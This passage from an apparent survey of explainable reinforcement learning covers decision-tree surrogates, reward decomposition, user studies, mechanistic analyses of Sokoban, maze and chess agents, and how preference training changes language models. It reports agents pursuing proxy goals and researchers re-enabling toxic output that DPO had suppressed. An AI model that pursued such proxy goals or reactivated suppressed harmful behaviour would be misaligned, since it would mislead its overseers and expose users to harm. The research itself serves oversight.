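The trees lost at most about 4 percent of performance, but they became far too large to read. Smaller trees play worse. In Pong, 127 nodes were enough for a score of 20 out of 21, while the smallest tree that broke even with its opponent had 31. Without the weighting, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance, so they may be larger than necessary. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that even in a very large tree, anyone can list the tests that led to a particular action.

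Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can check them. For five Pong positions, they calculated how far the observation could shift before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under three seconds. A similar check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the positions, and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

They also extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified one-player Pong perfectly in tests. A program that searches for logical counterexamples then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle wavered back and forth and could miss. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program proved that the repaired tree cannot lose from any of the starting positions they considered.

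The original network did not have this fault, so an engineer who studied the tree to understand the network would have been misled. The engineer could just as easily have missed a fault that only the network had. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has other faults. Their proof is useful only to someone who runs the tree instead of the network.

### Using readable policies from the start

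Policies that are readable from the start avoid the risk that a surrogate, a readable copy of a policy, will misrepresent the original. Saulières counts 54 works on such policies and 34 on surrogates, half of which use decision trees.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give an example of how simple a policy can be. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. From the car's position p and velocity v, their policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

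- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do not push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a car moving right at 0.03 gets scores of −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes it right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes it left. Near the bottom, the policy therefore pushes the car the way it is already going, as one pushes a child on a swing. A reader can work this out with a calculator in a few minutes.

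To test how well such policies can perform, Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small ones to imitate expert networks. These included trees, linear formulas like the one above, and networks small enough to write out. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the experts. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method. Trees tended to do better than the other types on Atari, but no type was best on every task.

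They measured readability in two ways because following one decision differs from reading the whole policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for how easy a decision is to follow, and the size of the program as a proxy for how easy the whole policy is to read. A deep tree can be quick to follow but very long to read, since each decision uses only one path through it.

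Like the reward trees, these policies need inputs that people can already interpret. The Atari policies received a list of objects and their positions instead of the pixels that other agents learn from. In recent work, another neural network often produces this list, which leaves part of the system opaque, and there is no equivalent list for a chat assistant.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

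A policy's Q-values show how strongly it favours one action over another, but not why. Reward decomposition breaks them into parts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes how the designer first sorts the rewards into types that people understand, such as points for treasure and losses for damage. During training, the agent receives each type as a separate number and learns a separate Q-value for each. It still picks the action with the highest total:

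Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where the sum runs over the reward types c. To explain why the agent chose a₁ over a₂, the designer calculates Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) for each type.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses an example from Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing gopher. The example has two types of reward, one related to the gopher and the other to the ground.

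| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Move left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The agent moved left because it predicted that doing so would bring much more reward from the gopher and only slightly less for the ground. If the two differences had been +0.396 and −0.390, it would have made the same choice for nearly the same reason, but a slight change in either estimate could have reversed that choice.

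*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the value Q into the reward expected at each future step. This shows whether the agent expects one large reward soon or many small rewards later.

Unlike saliency maps, reward decomposition has to be planned before training, and it works only if the reward is a sum of meaningful parts. A standard reward model outputs a single number, so its reward can't be decomposed this way. ArmoRM, with its 19 named scores, would be an exception. The differences also don't show what on the screen made the gopher seem profitable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, concludes that people need further explanation before they can act on such numbers.

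The labels can also mislead, because each one refers to the reward given in training, which may not be what the network learned to respond to. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had given the coin its own reward type. In the original levels, running right always led to the coin, so the agent would have learned a high coin value for running right. The decomposition would then have attributed the agent's choices to the coin, even though the agent ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

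### Key moments, imagined worlds and sentences

Watching everything an agent does takes too long, so some methods choose what to show. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, trace this idea to a 2018 method called Highlights, which uses the agent's Q-values to find informative or surprising moments and compiles them into a summary. A later version compares two agents by showing the moments where they disagree most. A summary can leave out a fault if the agent's Q-values make it look unimportant. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines summaries with reward decomposition, so that viewers see which rewards were involved in each clip.

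Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for the agent to act as someone expected. Saulières notes that they are rarer for reinforcement learning agents than other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generates them for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. A second network, trained on the same recordings in reverse order, predicts what came before. A person names the action they expected, the first network predicts its result, and the second works back from that result to a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken that action. The picture is only a prediction, and it is least reliable for situations unlike those in training.

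Language models can explain a policy's behaviour in sentences, but they tend to fill gaps with what a sensible agent would do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, therefore start by copying the policy into a decision tree. They then give the language model the tests in the tree that lead to the agent's current action and ask it to explain the action in terms of those tests.

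The main example is a simulated rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before clearing anything, but some of their moves would also have suited an agent that cleared rubble as it went. When the prompt included the tree's tests, GPT-4's explanations of such moves named the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases. Without the tests, the explanations were never right, even when the prompt included examples of the agent's earlier moves, because they relied on the assumption that a rescue agent would be rescuing people. Including the tests reduced invented details but did not eliminate them. Any mistake in the tree also carries over into the explanations.

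### Can people name the agent's goal?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or dying quickly. Each of 100 participants saw 16 game situations, four for each of four explanation methods, and had to identify the agent's goal. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

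| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| A video from the agent's training that starts in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| A description and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% |

The videos were the only explanation that let participants identify every goal more often than by guessing. Most of the reward charts' advantage over guessing came from the agent whose goal was to die, which was the only one with negative rewards. Participants identified that goal half the time, probably by noticing the minus signs, and did little better than chance on the other three. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people picked the goal for which they would have looked at the highlighted objects, but the network attended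 to different objects than a person would.

Participants were also overconfident. They said they were confident or very confident in 47 percent of their answers about saliency maps, and 24 percent of those were right. When the explanation was a sentence stating the next action, 21 percent of the answers they felt very confident about were right. They rated these sentences almost as easy to use as the videos (3.06 against 3.23 out of 5), although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different tasks that also found poor performance with high confidence.

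Some of the low scores may be due to the study rather than the methods. A few participants said the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey didn't check whether people were still paying attention. The agents sometimes played badly, which makes any goal harder to recognise. The most successful explanation was itself a video of the agent playing, and no group simply watched the agent play for longer, so the study doesn't show that any of these methods is better than plain observation.

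### Studies in which explanations helped

Zhang and colleagues showed 29 people a rescue agent's recent moves and asked them to predict its next one, first without an explanation and then with one. With explanations based on the decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's moves. The larger second ratio suggests that people predicted less accurately with the language model's explanations than with none. Predictions with the tree-based explanations were not significantly worse than those with explanations by a human expert.

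The participants could not reliably detect invented details. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but said they had rated it equally good or better because it could have been true of another agent.

Singh and colleagues asked 70 people to diagnose why agents had failed at a task. The agents had learned to make coffee in a simulated kitchen with odd ingredients such as lava, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object. Every participant watched the agent fail and saw four snapshots of the attempt. One group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of the situation the agent would have needed in order to act correctly. Participants then chose an object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent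 for the others.

The pictures helped most when an essential object had moved, with 86 percent finding the cause with them and 33 percent without. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, only 27 percent found the cause with the pictures and 3 percent without. Singh and colleagues had trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change would lead to a failure with one clear cause. Agents trained in more varied conditions are likely to fail for less obvious reasons.

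### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

People who train an agent through feedback also need to know whether the latest round made the policy better or worse. Solomon and colleagues tested this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then chose, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched their corrections and offered it as an update. In one group the system adopted every update automatically, and 65 percent of these updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards, so corrections given in good faith often failed to help.

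The other groups saw the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, when an update was harmful overall, people who saw the board they had corrected chose the better policy only 42.0 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference chose it 72.7 percent of the time.

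People who watched the corrected board were better at judging that board. When an update improved play there, 89.8 percent of them recognised it, compared with 77.7 percent of the people who saw the most different board. They also rated the demonstration higher for how well it showed the effect of their feedback. But they wrongly assumed that an improvement they could see would carry over to other boards.

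The researchers needed the true scoring rule, which they had written themselves, to choose the most revealing board. Developers who train a policy from human judgments do not have one, and if they used the learned reward instead, they could miss the cases where that reward is wrong. They could look for situations where the old and new policies act most differently, which requires no reward, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this method.

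### Why the results differ

These studies gave people different tasks, and *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several such tasks. A prediction of the agent's next action is easy to mark, but the action may also be easy to guess, and the prediction reveals little about an agent that needs hundreds of actions to reach its goal. Asking for the agent's overall goal tests understanding over a longer period. Questions about what would change the agent's behaviour are hard to use with counterfactual explanations, because the explanation often contains the answer.

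That is close to what happened in the coffee study. The generated picture could show the missing object where it ought to have been, so participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. This is a good way to diagnose a fault, but it doesn't require understanding the policy. Similarly, students in the Breakout study had to notice that one agent was attending to something outside the game, which the pixel map showed directly.

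The Ms. Pacman task required people to infer the agent's goal, but most of the explanations did not give them enough information to do so. An agent that takes a single step towards a dot may be trying to eat dots, escape a ghost or reach an energy pill. Saliency maps and action descriptions cover only that step, so even a completely accurate one is consistent with several goals. The training video showed many steps, and over many steps these goals lead to different behaviour.

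In the rescue study, the tree's tests contained no information about the next move, but that move usually served the same purpose as the current one, so an accurate account of the current move was enough to predict it. GPT-4's own predictions for agents that cleared rubble as they found it support this explanation. They were right 80 percent of the time when the agent was still on its way somewhere, but only 40 percent when the current move would complete the agent's immediate goal, so the next would serve a new one.

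An explanation can therefore help people answer one question about a policy and be useless for another, and how satisfied they are with it does not reliably show which questions it helps with. Satisfaction and trust rose with accuracy in the coffee study, but ratings had little to do with accuracy in the Ms. Pacman study, and all three kinds of demonstration got similar satisfaction scores in the feedback study.

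None of these studies required the explanation to describe how the network works. Zhang and colleagues accept that theirs may not, and argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, just as our ideas about a pet's motives help us live with it even if they are partly wrong. This argument is reasonable for a person working beside a robot in ordinary conditions, but weaker when someone needs to know what the agent will do in a rare and dangerous situation. For example, the tree for one-player Pong played as well as its network in every test game, but failed in a position where the network did not.

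## Finding the algorithm inside a trained policy

Researchers have to study the activity inside a network to find out how it chooses its moves, rather than how a simpler copy would. They have made the most progress with agents that play puzzles and board games, and the most detailed account so far is of an agent that plays Sokoban.

### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse laid out as a grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible. Researchers often use the game to study planning because good play depends on working out the consequences of a move well in advance.

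In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent with a design from Guez and colleagues (2019). Its network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for each of the grid's 64 squares. The network is recurrent, so it carries these numbers over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The agent is model-free, which means it has no component designed to predict how the game will respond to a move. It learned by trial and error over 250 million moves.

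Agents of this kind behave as if they plan. They solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network extra ticks of computation. But other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result.

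### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store any plan square by square. They gave every square two labels: the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The researchers could fill in the labels only after a game had ended, because the labels depend on what the agent did later.

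They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a chosen concept from a network's activations. If g stands for the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for one square, the probe gives each label k a score

score(k) = wₖ · g

and picks the label with the highest score. Each label has its own list of 32 weights, wₖ. With five possible labels, that makes 160 weights, far too few for the probe to solve the puzzle by itself. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the game's own description of the square.

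Most squares are "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high for a label only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and rarely gives it to other squares. They averaged this score over the five labels. For example, the comparison probe for the agent's steps scored 0.90 on "never", 0.23 on "right" and zero on the other three directions, for an average of 0.23. The ranges in the table cover the network's three layers.

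| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's activity at the square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Game board at the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's activity at the square and its neighbours | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Game board at the square and its neighbours | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The second row is a weak comparison, since a single square of the board isn't enough to predict a route. The last two rows are more informative. Seeing the neighbouring squares doubled the score of the probes that read the board but added little for those that read the network. The network had already gathered the relevant information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square being probed.

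### How the plan forms

If we draw the decoded labels as arrows on the board, they usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes change from tick to tick. In one level, the first route led down a corridor to a target, but pushing the box there would have blocked the corridor so that the agent couldn't get round it. Over the next few ticks, the route changed to a longer one that worked. In other levels, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can be much faster than searching from one end.

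These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them, and many come from levels designed to make the plan easy to see. In 1,000 ordinary games, they also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 ticks. The decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

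### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the agent acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues altered it by adding a probe's weights to the activity at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

This pushes the network towards representing the square as having label k. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. At each step they added "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had gone that way. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

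| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance can divert the agent from the short route. Their success varied widely between sets of random weights, but edits that used the probes' weights did better in every case.

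Making an agent play worse is easier than making it play better, so a test in which editing the plan improved its play is more convincing. In 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target sealed the corridor. The agent did this and failed every level, though it solved most of them when it was made to stand still for a while first. Editing the plan so that the agent would enter the corridor, or push the first box out of the way, let it solve levels without standing still first.

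### From a plan to the calculations that make it

The probes show that the network contains a plan but not how it produces one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculations that produce the plan in a separately trained network of the same design. They could read much of the plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers. Some are active wherever the agent will push a box right, others wherever it will walk up, and so on. They call these path channels.

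The network updates its channels with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel calculates new activity at a square from the current activity at that square and its neighbours. Four kinds of calculation build the plan:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start a piece of route beside them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time. The kernels that continue straight on have larger weights than those that turn, so a route turns mainly when it cannot continue.
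3. Walls produce negative activity. The extension kernels pass this back along the route that led to the wall, which erases it and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes cross or diverge, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the most active direction remains.

Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 7. The box has to be pushed right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the "push right" channel starts with activity at column 2, where the box is, and at column 6, next to the target. The first extension adds columns 3 and 5, and the second completes the route by adding column 4 from both sides.

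Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Suppressing one of the directions would then destroy part of a good plan. The network has separate channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and the suppression doesn't affect these. Once the first box has crossed, the activity for the second box shifts into the short-term channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by disabling them. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative activity at a wall positive, the plan went through the wall. They also used the account to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they met. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let the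 network solve a 40 × 40 level it had failed.

### How much of the agent this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Another 16 mark objects or pick out the next action, and 21 have no label. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also did this to 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

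The labels fit less well than these counts suggest. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 66 percent for the box channels but only 48 percent for channels that combine several directions, little better than the 40 percent for channels with no label. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their prediction method was simple. They also largely left a second memory in each layer out of their analysis, although disrupting it reduced the share of levels solved by 21 percent.

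The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns, and nobody knows how it chooses when to switch. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change the agent's route for no apparent reason. A stricter test would be to write the four calculations as an ordinary program and count how often the program chose the same moves as the network.

Editing the channels directly changed the agent's action more often than editing with probes did. The researchers tried to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 moves from ordinary levels. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for editing with a probe. For box movement, the rates were 86.3 and 82.5 percent. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that are often active at the same time as the ones that influence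 the agent's action. Bush and colleagues had much more success with probes for the agent's path, but they repeated their edits throughout a game, in levels built to offer two clear routes.

Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels. The algorithm therefore recurs across training runs, though a network of a different design might learn another one.

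### What the agent prefers

The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move, so shorter solutions scored higher. However, Taufeeque and colleagues suspected from the kernels that the network never compares route lengths and instead keeps whichever route connects first, normally the shorter one because it has fewer squares to fill in.

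The researchers tested this by starting the network with two half-built routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the agent took the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. In ordinary play nobody would notice the difference between preferring short routes and preferring routes that connect early, just as nobody would notice whether a CoinRun agent was seeking the coin or the right-hand wall. In this case, though, the researchers found the difference by reading the network's calculations, and then designed a test to expose it.

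Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Examples from Bush and colleagues offer some support for this. In these examples, a wall appears across the agent's planned route during play, and the agent forms a new route to the target. But the goal is only to connect boxes to targets on a grid, and the evidence does not extend to broader goals.

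### A maze network with two goals

A network can also have competing goals. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. A formula based on three distances in the maze predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. Being close to the cheese in a straight line made the agent more likely to go there, even after allowing for how far it had to walk.

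About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 that were active at the position of the cheese. They then raised one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, choosing one that corresponded to a different position. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to that position instead.

Editing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. It worked best for steering the agent to places near its usual path to the corner, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find. Removing the 11 channels would therefore probably not remove the goal completely.

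### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network has 109 million parameters and had learned to reproduce the results of searches. It takes one position and gives each legal move a probability, so any looking ahead has to happen inside the network.

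The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They applied activation patching, which replaces the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. The third move in each puzzle is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Patching the most important unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55. A probe also identified the square where the third move would land 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

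This is good evidence that the network uses future moves in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues do not know the algorithm that finds those moves. They also tested only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers alternative lines and looks ahead as far as the seventh move, though the signs at that distance were faint. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network uses them.

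### When the algorithm does not settle the move

Even a correctly identified algorithm may not determine what a policy does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

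The look-ahead had worked normally in these puzzles. The correct continuation was present in the network, and disrupting it made the correct first move even less likely. But the late layers favour safe play, and 87 percent of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues edited a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

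They also checked whether the training objective had caused the error by running the search that the network had learned to imitate. On average, the search gave 93 percent of its weight to the correct move. The error therefore came from what the network had learned, not from the objective, probably because cautious moves are usually good in ordinary games. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted the network's move in every one of these puzzles.

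### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

In most of these studies, researchers had to guess what the network might represent before looking for it. That works for Sokoban, where routes are an obvious guess, but a strong player may use ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. According to the paper's statement of significance, reprinted in *An example of AI representing concepts outside the current sphere* (2025), their method does not require knowing beforehand what the knowledge is or where to start.

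Schut and colleagues turned each concept into a set of puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied the solutions and were tested again, and all four improved. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and four people are too few to say how large the benefit is. The result suggests that people can learn concepts that a network represents, even ones nobody has named. It does not show how AlphaZero uses a concept to choose a move, and a grandmaster might reach the same moves by different reasoning.

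### Larger agents and learned rewards

The Sokoban, maze and chess networks all keep their activity on a grid that matches the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a given square. The activity of an agent that browses websites or writes software has no such layout. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

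Research on larger agents is less advanced. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), a paper on language models that operate web pages, finds that earlier studies of mechanisms in such agents cover only toy environments or fixed inputs. The causes of failure in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

None of the rewards in these studies came from human judgments. Researchers could probe an agent trained from human feedback in the same way, because the labels in Sokoban came from the agent's own later behaviour, but the findings would be harder to judge. Taufeeque and colleagues could tell that the agent's preference for early connections differed from its reward because the reward was a short written rule. With an agent trained on human comparisons, they could compare its preferences with the reward model, but they would not know whether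 a difference was the policy's error or the reward model's.

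## Explaining language models trained from feedback

Without a board on which to look for a language model's plans, researchers have tried to build explanations from four other kinds of evidence. Developers usually keep a copy of the model from before preference training, along with the comparisons used in that training. They can also question the trained model as often as they like and read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

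### What preference training changes inside the network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2, an early language model, before and after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) had taught it to avoid toxic language. In the original network they found directions that made toxic words more likely. Training left these directions almost unchanged but shifted the network's activity slightly, so that prompts no longer triggered them. The researchers could restore the toxic language by making the directions easier to trigger, which showed that the trained model still had an ability its polite output did not reveal.

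Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six training methods in three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. They trained a probe on each layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. If x_c is the network's activity at the last token of the preferred answer and x_r its activity at the last token of the rejected one, the probe learns a list of weights w that makes

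1 / (1 + exp(−w · (x_c − x_r)))

as high as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with w · x as the reward. If the probe does well, a very simple reward model could work from the policy's own activity.

The table compares the probes' results with the models' scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that another language model marked out of 10.

| Method | Feedback it learns from | How well probes read preferences | Llama's score (6.33 before) | Qwen's score (7.35 before) |
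|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Best of the six | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Each answer's score relative to others for the same prompt | Better than before | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | A score for each answer | About as before | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | Pairs, without a reference model | About as before | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | Pairs, with a reference model | Worse | 6.45 | 7.39 |
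| ORPO | Pairs, while also imitating the preferred answer | Worse | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Models whose preferences were easier to read did not give better answers. KTO made preferences easiest to read but slightly lowered both scores, while DPO made them harder to read and slightly raised both. These differences are too small to mean much with only one judge and 80 turns of conversation per model. ORPO's collapse is too large to be noise, but it may reflect a badly tuned run rather than the method itself, since the same training barely harmed SmolLM3.

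To find out what had happened to individual features, Sinha and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each of its features has one direction in the original model and one in the trained model. They compared the lengths of the two directions with

ρ = trained length / (original length + trained length)

A ρ near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a ρ near 0 means it has disappeared, and a ρ near 1 means it is new. A feature whose direction has length 3 in the original model and 1 in the trained model has a ρ of 0.25, so training has weakened it. The angle between the directions shows whether the feature has also rotated. Every method kept most of the original features, but DPO rotated many of them and ORPO weakened many of them. KTO kept them largely intact and added new ones that made preferences easier to read.

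This analysis describes what changed but doesn't show which changes altered the answers. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues did not edit any features or components to test their effects. They also cite evidence that crosscoders can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it is not. Another part of their analysis, which follows a single feature through each model, is hard to check because the paper describes autoencoders with 4,096 features but reports on features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132. All three "before" models had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparisons leave out any changes made by earlier training.

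### Tracing a bad answer to the comparisons behind it

Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer. Its developers may care less about which features rotated than about which of their 100,000 comparisons taught it to answer that way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, work from the reward model's last layer, which multiplies a list of numbers φ(x, y), for answer y to prompt x, by a list of weights θ to get the reward. Each training comparison i contributes the difference between its two answers:

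dᵢ = φ(xᵢ, chosen) − φ(xᵢ, rejected)

Training tries to make θ · dᵢ large. If the bad answer's own list is a weighted average of some of these differences, its reward is the same weighted average of their reward gaps, so Liu and colleagues treat those comparisons as the reason it scored well. They find them as follows:

1. Take the bad answer's φ. If no weighted average of the differences equals it, replace it with the nearest point that is one.
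2. Rank all the comparisons by how close their differences are to that point.
3. Add comparisons to a set, nearest first, until some weighted average of the set matches the point exactly.
4. Report the set and the weights.

For example, let the bad answer's list be (2, 1) and the weights θ be (1, 2), so that its reward is 4. Two comparisons have differences of (3, 1) and (1, 1), with reward gaps of 5 and 3. Adding half of each difference gives the bad answer's list, (2, 1), and adding half of each gap gives its reward, 4. The explanation is that these two comparisons contributed equally.

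Because the method matches one answer against differences between answers, it may attribute the same behaviour to different comparisons if the same numbers are added to φ for every answer. This addition changes the bad answer's φ but leaves every difference unchanged, and every ranking too, because all the rewards shift by the same amount. The method also assumes that the policy gave the answer because the reward model scored it highly. That assumption fails for errors like CoinRun's, where the reward was right but the policy learned something else. Liu and colleagues consider only misleading comparisons, so the method can't identify a cause when the error arose because the data never covered the case.

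They test their explanations by using them to correct the policy's bad answers. First, they run the reward model's training in reverse on the suspect comparisons, which makes it less likely to predict those choices. They do this rather than delete the comparisons and start again because retraining would take a lot of computation, and comparisons that mislead the model on one prompt may help it on others. They then train the policy on the revised reward, but only for the prompts it had answered badly, with a penalty for changing its answers to the rest.

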